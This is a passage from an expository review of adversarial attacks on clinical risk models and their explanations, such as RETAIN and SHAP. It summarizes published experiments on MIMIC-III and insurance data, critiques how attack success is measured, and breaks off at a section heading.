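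| Scarce treatment | One patient looks more urgent than the others | A doctor who writes in the record, or a patient who exaggerates symptoms |
| Sabotage | A very ill patient looks safe | An employee, or an intruder with a stolen login |

An attacker also has to know which change will work. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that take tables of data as input, and sorts attackers by what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit records and see the predictions. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights.

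The people who can most easily change a record usually know little about the model. A coder can routinely add diagnoses but has probably never seen the model's weights. The vendor's engineers have the weights but can't edit a patient's chart. A black-box attack doesn't require the weights, but it does require many trial predictions on altered records, and a coder who tested 60 versions of a live record would leave evidence of the attempts.

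There is little evidence that anyone has done this to a clinical risk model. All the attacks described below are experiments on stored data, with no real intruder or insurance claim. Some hospitals do choose codes for payment reasons, but they can do that without a model, so the practice is evidence of a motive and little else.

### An attack or a test of the model

Researchers also use attacks to test how fragile a model is. These tests matter even if nobody is trying to falsify records, because a nurse's typing error can have the same effect as a forged value. The developer running the test owns the model, so they have any white-box access the attack requires.

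A successful attack on an image classifier is a mistake by the classifier, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But an altered health record describes a different patient. If the lactate changes from 4.1 to 1.9, a good model should lower the risk. Dyrmishi and colleagues use the term semantic preservation for a change that leaves the correct answer the same, and they found that only six of the 53 studies took it into account.

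Kireev and colleagues, whose study is in the review, argue that this requirement suits tables poorly. In their view, the threat is real if the attacker achieves his aim with a record that could exist, even if the correct answer for that record has changed. This seems right for fraud, where the insurer loses money whether or not the model made a mistake. It seems wrong for testing the model, because a new prediction counts against the model only if a doctor would consider the change to the record unimportant. A success rate that alarms an insurer's fraud department can therefore be meaningless to the model's developer.

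### Why a limit made for images fails

For images, researchers often limit the largest change to any single pixel. If x is the original and x′ the altered version, the limit is

max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε,

where i runs over the pixels and ε is a small number. This works well because every pixel is on the same scale, and nobody notices if each one gets very slightly brighter.

A developer can put laboratory values on a common scale too, by setting each test's lowest value in the data to 0 and its highest to 1. But equal steps on that scale still mean different things for different tests. The ranges in this table are invented.

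| Entry | Range | A change of 0.1 | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 50–250 mmHg | 20 mmHg | 130 becomes 110, and both are unremarkable |
| Blood pH | 6.8–7.8 | 0.1 | 7.40 becomes 7.30, and normal blood is now too acidic |
| Platelets | 0–1,000 (thousands per microliter) | 100 | 350 becomes 250, which is harmless, or 110 becomes 10, which risks severe bleeding |
| Code for a heart attack | 0 or 1 | Impossible | The code is either there or not |

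Limiting the size of each change works worst for codes. Adding any code is a change of 1, whether the code is for earwax or a heart attack, so a limit below 1 forbids every change to the codes and a limit of 1 allows them all.

The limit also doesn't depend on how many entries change or when they were recorded. Lowering all 48 hourly blood pressures by 2 mmHg counts as a much smaller change than replacing one lactate result, even though the forger would have to rewrite 48 monitor readings. Altering a value from hour 6 counts the same as altering one from hour 46 by the same amount.

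In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a model that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu used answers from an American household survey, not hospital records, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted class of someone the model had classified correctly.

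The strongest of the six attack methods succeeded in 64.7% of cases, averaged over seven values of ε. Its success rate was 36.5% at the smallest value, 0.1, and 91.1% at the largest, 2.0. The answers ran from −1 to 1, so an ε of 2.0 puts no limit on how far each answer can move within its scale. Liu acknowledges that people would easily spot some of these changes, such as an age changed from 20 to 60.

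Limits of this general kind are still common. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 34 of the 53 studies built one into the attack's objective, probably because such limits came with methods designed for images and nobody has agreed on a replacement.

### Changing fewer entries

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) preferred a few larger changes to many tiny ones. They worried that changing many entries at once can add a disease the patient doesn't have. For example, an attack that adds both high blood pressure and heart failure to the record of someone who had neither effectively creates a new heart patient.

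One study trained a recurrent network on 37,559 intensive care records from MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. Each record had six vital signs and 13 laboratory values for each of 48 hours, or 912 cells in total. The attack searched for changes to these cells that would flip the prediction between survival and death. A penalty on the total change kept most cells at their original values.

For more than half of the patients the model predicted would survive, the attack could change the prediction to death by altering about 3% of the cells, each by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder.

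Three percent of 912 cells is about 27. Sun and colleagues filled missing values with the patient's own average, so some of those cells may hold numbers that nobody measured. An attacker who wanted to change such a value in a real record would have to add a made-up blood test result. This matters less for the study's purpose, which was to find the measurements that staff should check most carefully, and Sun and colleagues say they did not strictly constrain the attacks.

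They chose the best altered record for each patient by a distance that combines size and number:

D = √(M² + 2P²).

M is the largest change to any cell and P is the share of cells changed. The 2 is meant to give the number of changes more weight, but the largest change still dominates D. With M = 0.15 and P = 0.03, D is 0.156. Doubling the number of changed cells raises D to 0.172, while doubling the largest change raises it to 0.303.

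The attacks mostly altered measurements from recent hours, although sodium, breathing rate and oxygen level were often more vulnerable earlier. Sun and colleagues also ranked the 19 measurements by susceptibility. Sodium ranked first for changing a prediction from survival to death, and creatinine ranked first for the reverse. Lactate ranked 16th in one direction and third in the other, so which values ward staff should double-check depends on which error they most want to avoid.

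I would not rely too heavily on the ranking, because the score multiplies how often the attack altered a measurement by the largest change it made. A measurement that had to change a lot to alter the prediction can therefore rank above one that needed only a small change.

### From laboratory values to codes

A diagnosis code is either present or absent and can't change by 0.15, so attacks on codes need another way to measure the size of a change. The simplest is to count the codes that differ. In *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to change as few entries as possible over a patient's history and to keep the risk of detection low. They judged success by the model's performance across patients. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a model that finds every case without false alarms, fell from 0.5 to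 0.08.

One attack method used the model's attention weights to help choose which record entries to change. Weights that might explain a prediction to a doctor can therefore also help an attacker find the entries worth changing.

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) restricted the attacker more. The attacker could see only the model's predictions, could reach at most 20 of a patient's visits, and could replace at most five diagnosis codes, each with another from the same disease category. The data were insurance claims for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, with roughly 40 visits per patient and four or five codes per visit, so five codes are about 3% of a typical history.

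An attack succeeded if it flipped a correct prediction. The table gives successes as a share of all test patients, including those the model had misclassified before the attack, so the share among correctly classified patients would be higher.

| Disease | RETAIN | SAnD, a transformer | HiTANet, which uses visit times | Random changes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 9.0% | 3.5% | 23.1% | 1.0% |
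| Kidney disease | 8.8% | 12.9% | 21.9% | 1.3% |
| Dementia | 14.7% | 4.4% | 26.8% | 1.2% |

The last column shows that five random substitutions hardly ever changed a prediction, so ordinary coding mistakes of this kind are probably a minor problem for these models. The danger comes from someone who deliberately searches for five substitutions that do change it.

Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as a defense because SAnD resisted attacks well for heart failure and dementia. This advice is weak, because SAnD did worse than RETAIN for kidney disease. Their other suggestion, to restrict who can see patients' records, is better supported. When the attacker had access to 40 visits instead of 20, the attack's success rate against HiTANet on heart failure rose from 23.1% to 31.3%.

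They also ran the attack by An and colleagues against RETAIN, with access to the model's internals. It succeeded for 12.3% of heart failure patients, 10.9% of kidney patients and 11.4% of dementia patients. This access helped for two of the three diseases, but not by a large margin.

### Codes that are close in meaning

Counting changed codes treats every code alike, so removing a code for nausea is as big a change as adding one for a heart attack. In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) instead tried to measure how much the meaning of a record changes. They attacked survival models, which estimate the time until an event and can therefore rank patients by urgency. They fear that such an attack could cause a critically ill patient to lose an intensive care bed to someone less urgent.

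The attack can remove, replace or add codes, using only the model's predictions. New codes have to pass two checks:

- The code must be a close relative of one the patient already has, according to a medical ontology, which is a tree that groups related diseases and drugs.
- The two codes must often occur together. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are close relatives, for instance, but hardly anyone has both.

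A separate neural network then turns the original and the altered record into lists of numbers, E and E*, and the attack must keep their similarity at 0.90 or higher:

similarity = (E · E*) / (|E| |E*|).

The data came from 77,809 hospital patients, and the event was acute kidney injury. The team measured success mainly by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Guessing would give a C-index of 0.5. The attack lowered the C-index of one model, DeepSurv, from 0.693 to 0.057, which means the model put about 94% of pairs in the wrong order.

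The attack produced this large effect by altering records across the whole test group and using the true order in which patients developed kidney injury, which an attacker on a ward would not have. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might approximate this order from doctors' early judgments or an earlier accurate analysis. The attack also did much less damage when the group contained only patients with a recorded kidney injury, where DeepSurv's C-index fell from 0.550 to 0.413.

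The similarity score is also hard to trust, because it can be high even when a doctor who knew the patient would probably not consider the two records the same history. In the paper's case study, the attack removed two of a record's 44 codes, replaced four and added five, and the similarity was still 0.96.

Across all attacks, the diagnosis added most often was a heart attack. The patient would already have had a related code, but few doctors would overlook a heart attack. The paper cites evidence that a heart attack makes acute kidney injury 2.6 times as likely, so a good model should respond to one. The score came from a network trained on survival data, and the team didn't ask clinicians whether they agreed with it.

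### Rules for a believable record

Distance measures can't determine whether an altered record could belong to a real patient, so researchers use rules to check this. Dyrmishi and colleagues identify three kinds of rules, and health records need a fourth.

| Rule | Example for the invented patient | Studies that apply it, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries can change | His age stays 67 | 33 |
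| Permitted values | A diagnosis code must exist | 38 |
| Relations between variables | Systolic pressure stays above diastolic pressure | 28 |
| Consistency over time | Creatinine can't drop by two thirds in an hour | Not counted separately |

Only 13 studies applied all three kinds that the review counts. The review covers health, banking, network security and other fields, so these figures don't show how careful medical researchers are.

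A study of these attacks should let an attacker change only the entries that such a person could change in practice. A medical coder can alter diagnoses but not the heart rates that a monitor sends straight to the record. A patient can exaggerate his pain but can't edit his potassium results. A study that lets one attacker change all of these assumes unusually wide access.

Permitted values are the easiest rule to apply, and relations are the hardest, because someone has to know them. In 14 studies, researchers wrote them down by hand. Others used a generative model that had learned what normal data look like, but Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

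Substitutions that each look fine on their own can make a patient's record inconsistent over time, which is easy to overlook. In an example from Ye and colleagues, three substitutions lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. One replaced alcohol abuse at the second visit with a code for alcohol dependence in remission, but the third and fourth visits still listed alcohol abuse. A relapse could explain this sequence, though a careful reader might question it.

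Other parts of the chart can also reveal a forged value. A lactate changed to 1.9, for example, would contradict a note from the same hour that reads "lactate 4.1, repeat at 8 pm". Sun and colleagues altered only measurements, and Ye and colleagues altered only diagnosis codes, so neither attack had to stay consistent with the notes.

Real records contain many contradictions. Doctors forget to list a chronic disease at one visit and list it again at the next. A rule strict enough to catch every forgery would also reject many genuine records, so researchers should first run their rules on unaltered records and report how many they reject.

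### A rule that rejects real patients

One of the 247 medical rules in Liu's study caps systolic blood pressure at 140 mmHg for people under 60, 150 from 60 to 79, and 160 from the age of 80. These are sensible treatment targets, but plenty of patients exceed them. Many guidelines define high blood pressure as a systolic pressure of 140 or more, so the rule treats many readings typical of a very common disease as impossible.

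The mistake could distort a test in both directions. The rule would forbid an attack that raised a 50-year-old's pressure from 135 to 165, even though the altered record would look ordinary, so the model would seem safer than it is. But if a patient's true pressure was 170, Liu's procedure for repairing forbidden values would lower it to the cap. This could change the prediction on its own, and the test would wrongly attribute the change to the attack.

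Another rule requires people with diabetes to have raised glucose, but many well-treated patients don't. The paper is also inconsistent about blood pressure. An appendix gives a rise from 120 to 144 as an example of a plausible change and uses a range of 80 to 200.

In this experiment, the cap made no difference because blood pressure is not among the 50 survey answers the model used. The paper also reports a 97.6% success rate in producing clinically plausible records, but this is the share of combinations of attack method and settings (41 of 42) that passed a first check of permitted values, not the share of altered records that were plausible.

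A better rule would allow a much wider range of possible values and then compare each value with the patient's own history. The invented patient is 67, and his blood pressure has been falling for hours. A sudden reading of 148 would pass Liu's rule, but a nurse would check the arterial line.

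## Attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction

A prediction attack makes the risk score wrong, which a doctor who knows the patient may notice. An explanation attack leaves the predicted class unchanged but changes the reasons shown under it. The invented patient's risk would still be 35%, but the older lactate result might replace the latest one at the top of the list, and a doctor could conclude that the most dangerous period had passed.

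The idea comes from image research. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, called an explanation fragile if someone can make a picture that looks the same as the original and gets the same label but a substantially different explanation. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and searched for small pixel changes that would move the area the explanation highlighted. In one photograph, the network still labeled the image a trailer truck, but the highlighting moved to a cloud above the truck. They measured the change partly by top-K overlap, the number of entries that are among the K largest contributions both before and after the attack, with K set to 1,000 pixels. Random noise of the same size left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, and the deliberate attacks left far fewer. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that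 the highlighting still correctly showed what the network was sensitive to in each picture, but that this sensitivity changed abruptly between two nearly identical pictures.

Razmi, Lou and colleagues (2023) describe their attack in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models Using Electronic Health Records* as the first of its kind on models that use sequential health records. They attacked RETAIN, the recurrent network whose contribution scores come from the same calculation as its prediction.

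The motive for changing only the explanation is less obvious than the motive for changing a risk score. An attacker would most likely do it to influence what the doctor does next, since an explanation directs her attention. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses the highlighted part of an image to decide where to take a biopsy. Nobody seems to have reported an attack like this in a real hospital.

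### Three aims in one search

The attack starts from a patient's record X and searches for an altered record X′ that minimizes the following total. The letters differ from the paper's, which reuses α and β for something other than RETAIN's weights.

λ₁ ‖E(X′) − T‖ + λ₂ ‖X′ − X‖₁ + λ₃ max(0, s_other(X′) − s_orig(X′))

E(X′) is the full table of contributions for the altered record, and T is the table the attacker wants to see. The model scores each class before converting the scores into probabilities. s_orig is the score of the class it originally predicted, and s_other is the score of the other class. The three λs set how much each aim counts.

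The first term shrinks as the contributions approach the target. Razmi and colleagues take the target from real explanations, such as the one for a randomly chosen patient or the average over patients in the other class. They consider this more realistic than pushing the contributions as far as possible from the original ones in any direction. That seems right, since a doctor might question a list of reasons unlike the list for any patient she has treated.

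The second term adds up the sizes of all the changes to the record instead of limiting only the largest one. If every variable is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, lowering all 48 hourly blood pressures by 2 mmHg changes each by 0.01, for a total of 0.48. Replacing the lactate of 4.1 with 1.9 changes one cell by about 0.11, if the lactate scale runs from 0 to 20. The lactate forgery therefore counts as the smaller of the two, which reverses the earlier ranking.

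The search therefore tends to make a few large changes. Razmi and colleagues think this suits health records, where many cells hold zeros or filled-in values that carry little information. But the sum does not measure whether the altered record is believable.

The third term is zero as long as the original class has the higher score, and grows once the other class's score exceeds it. If the cutoff is 50%, the invented patient's risk could rise from 35% to 49% without increasing this term. The team also tried two versions of the attack with a stricter third term.

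### Why RETAIN is harder to attack

In RETAIN, the contributions and a constant add up to the log-odds, which the model then converts to the risk. An attacker who wants to change the explanation but not the risk must therefore offset increases in some contributions with equal decreases in others. By contrast, the gradient map of an image network has no total that an attacker must preserve.

In a logistic regression, an attacker can't change an entry's contribution without changing the entry itself. Each contribution is a fixed weight times a value, so lactate's contribution changes only if the lactate value changes. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about gradients. A purely linear model has the same gradient for every input, so changing the input can't change the gradient. RETAIN's weights, however, depend on the whole record, so altering one entry can change the contributions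 of unaltered entries.

The toy model from earlier shows the effect. It gave the patient visit weights α of (0.2, 0.8) and β of (0.5, 0.9). Suppose a small change elsewhere in the record, which itself contributed almost nothing to the prediction, moved α to (0.6, 0.4) and β to (0.52, 0.5).

| Entry | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate, hours 24–36 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
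| High lactate, hours 36–48 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Noradrenaline, hours 36–48 | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The predicted risk is 35% before and after the attack. Before the attack, the latest lactate contributed most to the prediction, partly offset by the drug. Afterwards, the older lactate contributes most and the drug has little effect. Both columns correctly describe how the model reached its prediction from the record it received, so a faithful explanation does not protect against this kind of attack.

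A real search rarely keeps the total exactly the same. Razmi and colleagues found that pushing the contributions towards the target sometimes flipped the predicted class. When it did, their procedure halved the weight on the explanation and doubled the weight on the class, repeating this until the original class returned. It then took a few more steps away from the dividing line between the classes and restored the starting weights. If the original class did not return, the attack failed for that patient. From all the altered records that kept the original class, the procedure selected the one whose contributions were closest to the target.

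The search follows the model's gradients, so the attacker needs the model's weights. Later work on images suggests that this requirement may not last. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack that needs neither the weights nor the design of the network. It alters the original image in a single step, using the explanation of another image from the class that the model ranked second. The paper suggests that the approach could also work on time series and tables, but does not demonstrate this.

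Such an attack still requires access to explanations, which a hospital shows to everyone who opens the chart. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* (Imam, 2024) warns that attackers can learn from explanations how an otherwise closed model works. Hiding the explanations from clinicians would defeat the purpose of providing them. Limiting how many altered records one person can submit seems more sensible.

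### Three measures of a changed explanation

The measure that Ghorbani and colleagues used for photographs can't be applied directly to health records. A record with 19 variables over 48 hours has only 912 cells, so a top 1,000 would include all of them. Razmi and colleagues had other reasons to look for alternatives, arguing that clinicians care whether an entry raised or lowered the risk, that different variables mean different things, and that some hours matter more than others.

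Their first measure is top-K overlap with a condition on the sign. Let B be the K entries with the largest contributions, by absolute size, before the attack, and A the K largest after it. Then

overlap = the number of entries c in both A and B for which E(X′)_c × E(X)_c > 0.

The product is positive only if the entry's contribution has the same sign before and after the attack. In the toy example with K = 2, the top two entries were the later lactate and noradrenaline before the attack, and the two lactate results after it. The later lactate is in both pairs and its contribution is positive both times, so the overlap is 1. If an attack had instead changed noradrenaline's contribution from −0.43 to +0.43, the drug would have stayed in the top two but would not have counted towards the overlap.

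The second measure takes the same overlap separately at each time and adds up the results:

time-weighted overlap = Σ_t φ_t × overlap_t.

The weight φ_t represents how much time t matters. It can be based on medical knowledge, for instance by giving more weight to certain times before the disease begins, or derived from the model. To derive it from the model, Razmi and colleagues suggest taking 100 untampered records chosen at random, adding up the contributions at each time, and averaging over the records.

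The toy patient has only two variables, so K can be at most 2. With K = 1, the overlap is 1 in both periods because lactate contributes most in each, before and after the attack. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the total is also 1, the highest possible value. This measure compares which variables matter most within each period, not which period matters most.

The third measure does not rank anything. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where moving more of it, or moving it further, takes more effort. Razmi and colleagues compute this distance for each variable's contributions before and after the attack, and add up the results:

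distance = Σ_j W₁(E(X′)_j, E(X)_j),

where j runs over the variables and W₁ is the simplest version of the distance. They handle the variables one at a time because a change in the contributions of temperature is not the same sort of thing as a change in those of potassium.

None of these measures yet says whether the attack reached its target. An explanation can move a long way from the original and still look nothing like the one the attacker wanted. The team therefore divides closeness to the target by closeness to the original:

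ratio = overlap(after, target) / overlap(after, original).

Suppose the new explanation shares six of its ten largest contributions with the target and three with the original. The ratio is then 2, and any ratio above 1 means that the new explanation resembles the target more than it resembles the original. The time-weighted overlap works the same way. For the Wasserstein distance, a successful attack gives a ratio below 1, because the new explanation is closer to the target than to the original.

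### What happened on MIMIC-III

Razmi and colleagues used intensive care records from MIMIC-III, in the version that Sun and colleagues had prepared for their earlier prediction attack. The data covered 3,177 patients who died and 30,344 who survived. The records had the same 19 variables over 48 hours, again with missing values replaced by averages. Razmi and colleagues trained RETAIN on 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

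The model had an AUROC of 0.92, an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.86. Predicting survival for every one of these patients would have given a higher accuracy, 0.91. The model's lower accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that identifies more of the patients who die will usually also raise more false alarms. But the predicted class that an attack leaves unchanged may already be wrong for about one patient in seven.

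In the paper's worked example, the attack made a few large changes to one patient's record, which shifted the contributions of three variables over the last hours from their original course towards the target's. Across patients, the attack moved the contributions closer to the target when the penalty on changes to the record was weaker. RADAR, a detector that had caught every conventional prediction attack on this model, caught far fewer of these explanation attacks.

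When Razmi and colleagues removed the penalty on changes, the attack concentrated its changes in the latest hours. RETAIN's largest contributions were also in those hours, and many contributions from earlier hours were close to zero. They therefore recommend a small K, because a large one fills the list with entries that hardly mattered before or after the attack, and their overlap is not very informative.

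A forger's changes are probably easiest to notice in the latest hours of the record, because the nurse who has just drawn the blood knows roughly what to expect and the team will discuss the newest results on the next round. Staff are unlikely to look again at older results, such as a sodium result from hour 6.

The RETAIN experiment compares three versions of the attack with one another, but not with random changes of the same size. In the photographs, random noise alone displaced more than 70% of the top pixels, so part of the attack's apparent effect came from the explanation's sensitivity to noise. If RETAIN's contributions are similarly sensitive, a slightly miscalibrated monitor could rearrange the list of reasons every day, even without an attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues found that smaller images were harder to attack than larger ones, and they argue that fragility grows with the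 number of inputs. By that reasoning, the explanation for a record of 912 cells should be less fragile than one for a photograph, but this would have to be tested.

### Cleaning the record before explaining it

Razmi and colleagues also propose a defense that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from that list. They trained one on untampered records, so it learned what ordinary records look like and tends to lose whatever doesn't fit. At prediction time, the autoencoder rebuilds the suspect record, and RETAIN explains the rebuilt version.

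They give two reasons why this should work. First, the attack makes a few large changes to entries that matter, and an autoencoder smooths out anomalies of that kind. Second, the values in the hours around a forged one are unaltered, so if someone changes a single blood pressure reading, the readings before and after it show roughly what it must have been.

The team compared this defense with SmoothGrad, a common method from image research. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, and averages their explanations. SmoothGrad worked best with 50 copies. On 100 records, the autoencoder restored the explanations better than SmoothGrad by all three measures. It also needs only one run of the model per patient.

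This result is encouraging, but the test used only one version of the attack, aimed at RETAIN without an autoencoder in front of it. Defenses often look strong against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Testing how much of the benefit remains would require an attack aimed at both networks together.

A bigger worry for a hospital is that the autoencoder may smooth out real changes in a patient's record. The invented patient's lactate really jumped from 2.4 to 4.1, but a network that has learned to suppress sudden, isolated changes may lower the 4.1 to about 3. The explanation would then play down the result that the doctor most needs to see. The three measures covered only attacked records, so they can't show how much the defense harms explanations for patients whose records weren't attacked.

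If the risk were still computed from the original record, the 35% and the reasons listed for it would also come from different sets of values. Computing the risk from the rebuilt record as well would solve this, but the score might then react late when a patient gets worse.

No clinician judged any of the original, attacked or repaired explanations in the study. Razmi and colleagues refer several times to what clinicians care about and let this shape their measures, but the experiment can't show whether a doctor would have noticed the attack, been misled by it, or found the repaired explanation more useful than the attacked one.

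No other group appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. Even a review of medical software, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), describes the standard attack on a ranking as one that makes the most important pixels look less important. Most research since the experiment studies a different problem, because it either lets the prediction change or leaves the patient's record unchanged.

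### When the prediction changes and the explanation stays

Monitoring a model's explanations might help catch attacks on its predictions. An attack that forces a wrong prediction has to make the model rely on something unusual, and the contributions that the explanation assigns to each input might show this.

In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed tested whether SHAP values can be used to detect altered records. They altered MIMIC-III records with the longitudinal attack of An and colleagues, which reduced RETAIN's accuracy in predicting death from 81% to 43%. They then trained a small network to distinguish the SHAP values of genuine records from those of altered ones, and its accuracy was 77%. On a second dataset, where RETAIN predicted high blood pressure, the detection network's accuracy was 81%.

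So attacks on the prediction do change the explanation detectably, but 77% accuracy is low for an alarm. If the detector errs equally often on tampered and genuine records, it will flag 23 of every 100 genuine ones. In a hospital where tampering is very rare, nearly every warning would be false, and clinicians already complain of too many alarms.

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) uses the same idea to grade attacks. It counts how many altered records, including some from intensive care, have at least one abnormal SHAP value. An attack scores well if it changes the prediction but leaves the explanation looking normal.

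In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed the problem set by Razmi and colleagues. Their attack, TSEF, makes a model predict a wrong class chosen by the attacker while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original class. It assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the explanation method. They tested it on artificial data and on recordings that included heart tracings, but not on health records. Li Xiong worked on both papers.

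The table gives results for TIMEX++, one of the three explanation methods attacked. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve for recovering the original reasons, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Attack | Predictions changed as intended | Agreement with the original reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | Ordinary prediction attack | 84.6% | 0.258 |
| Artificial series | TSEF | 84.8% | 0.845 |
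| Heart tracings | Random noise | 9.3% | 0.636 |
| Heart tracings | Ordinary prediction attack | 94.6% | 0.639 |
| Heart tracings | TSEF | 95.1% | 0.713 |

On the artificial series, TSEF and the ordinary attack were equally successful at changing the prediction, but the ordinary attack scrambled the explanation while TSEF left it largely intact. Wang and colleagues conclude that a stable explanation is a misleading sign of a reliable decision.

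I find the results on heart tracings more worrying. The ordinary attack changed almost 95% of the predictions, while random noise rarely changed one. Yet the explanations agreed with the originals about as well after the attack as after the noise, even though the attacker made no effort to preserve them. Someone monitoring the explanations for sudden shifts would have seen little sign of the attack, even without TSEF.

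The two attacks violate opposite halves of the Toronto paper's consistency requirement. TSEF keeps the explanation fixed when the prediction changes, and the attack on RETAIN changes the explanation for no clinical reason. A hospital that tested for only one of these failures could easily miss the other.

### Changing SHAP values without touching the record

An attacker may not need to alter any patient's data to change a SHAP explanation. The threat in these studies comes from whoever builds or runs the model. For example, a company that sells a risk model might want to hide that the model relies on a patient's sex or insurance, and a hospital might be using SHAP to check for that.

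*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) summarizes two earlier ways to change an explanation without changing the prediction. The first is to build a model that is unfair to real people but behaves fairly on other inputs. SHAP runs the model on many artificial mixtures of records, so much of its calculation uses the model's fair outputs. The second is to alter the group of records that SHAP uses as its baseline until a variable the attacker wants to hide gets a smaller score.

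An attacker can easily change the explanation by choosing which patients are in the baseline. If they all have the same insurance as the invented patient, insurance gets a score of zero however heavily the model relies on it. The calculation is correct, and a reader who doesn't know who was in the baseline can't tell that anything is wrong.

The same paper's own contribution is to show that ordinary data preparation, such as turning an exact age into an age band, can change the SHAP explanation of the same model. This route is more mundane and therefore harder to police. An analyst could have good reasons for any of these choices, but someone with worse motives could try several and keep the one that gives the most convenient explanation. The hospital would see only a routine decision about how to store a variable.

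Other attacks interfere with the model's output. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) tests whether SHAP reveals that someone has reshuffled a model's outputs to favor people with a protected attribute, and demonstrates a version of the attack that SHAP does not reveal. One of the paper's three datasets holds 520 diabetes-risk records that include symptoms such as weakness and itching, with sex and age as the protected attributes. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) introduces another family of shuffling attacks and tests them on diabetes data from Bangladesh. The attacker can adjust their strength, from almost imperceptible changes to obvious ones, to control how fair the model appears.

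These experiments differ from hospital use. A table of 520 people and their symptoms has no times, missing lactate results or drug orders, and most of the experiments concern whether a model is fair rather than why one patient's risk is high. But the attacker needs much less access than in the attack on RETAIN. Controlling the software that computes the explanation is enough, and the vendor usually does control it. The attacker doesn't have to break into a chart or invent a blood result. A hospital that uses SHAP to check a model it has bought should choose the baseline patients itself, ask how the developer coded each variable, and rerun the explanations with a different baseline to see which reasons remain.

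## How to judge whether an attack on an explanation succeeded

An attack on a prediction succeeds if it flips the predicted class. Razmi and colleagues point out that explanations have no such yes-or-no test, because an explanation is a table of numbers and almost any change to the record will shift some of them. A success criterion for attacks on explanations therefore has to specify which shifts matter. Their three measures for health records (signed top-K overlap, a time-weighted version of it, and the Wasserstein distance) are a serious attempt to do this, but a small example shows where they go wrong.

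### Three changes to one explanation

The example, including its model and numbers, is invented. The table gives the model's contributions for the intensive care patient in the last two hours before the prediction. In this example, the laboratory measured lactate in both hours.

| Variable | Hour 47 | Hour 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Noradrenaline | 0 | −0.25 |
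| Heart rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.70. With a constant of −1.31, the log-odds are −0.61 and the risk is 35%. Suppose an attacker can change this table in three ways without changing the risk.

In Case A, the score for systolic pressure at hour 48 goes from 0.30 to −0.25, and the score for noradrenaline goes from −0.25 to 0.30. The low blood pressure now appears to lower the predicted risk, and the drug appears to raise it.

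In Case B, lactate's two contributions swap hours, so the newest result seems to matter much less than the one before it.

Case C adds two variables, creatinine and urea. Before the attack, creatinine contributes 0.35 at hour 48 and urea contributes nothing. Lowering the constant to −1.66 keeps the risk at 35%. The attack moves the whole 0.35 from creatinine to urea. Both measure how well the kidneys work, so the doctor still sees a kidney problem of the same size at the same hour.

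The next table gives scores for the three cases. The top-3 columns compare the three largest contributions across all hours. The hourly column compares the largest contribution in each hour, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The last column ignores the order of the hours.

| Case | Top-3 overlap, unsigned | Top-3 overlap, signed | Top-1 overlap by hour | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: signs reverse | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.55 |
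| B: lactate swaps hours | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.3 of 1 | 0 |
| C: creatinine becomes urea | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.35 |

Case A shows why the sign matters. Two of the three main reasons changed sign after the attack, but the unsigned overlap from image research would show no change. The hourly measure also gives Case A a perfect score, because lactate has the largest contribution in every hour both before and after the attack.

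Signed top-3 overlap is the only measure that changes in all three cases, but it gives the same score to Case B, which could mislead a doctor, and Case C, which could not. The Wasserstein distance ranks these two in the wrong order, with 0 for Case B and 0.35 for Case C.

The choice of K can also change which attack appears more damaging. With K = 3, Case A does more damage than Case B by signed overlap, but with K = 1, Case A leaves the top entry unchanged and Case B replaces it. A researcher who reports only one value of K can therefore determine the result of the comparison, perhaps without meaning to.

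### Time and the Wasserstein distance

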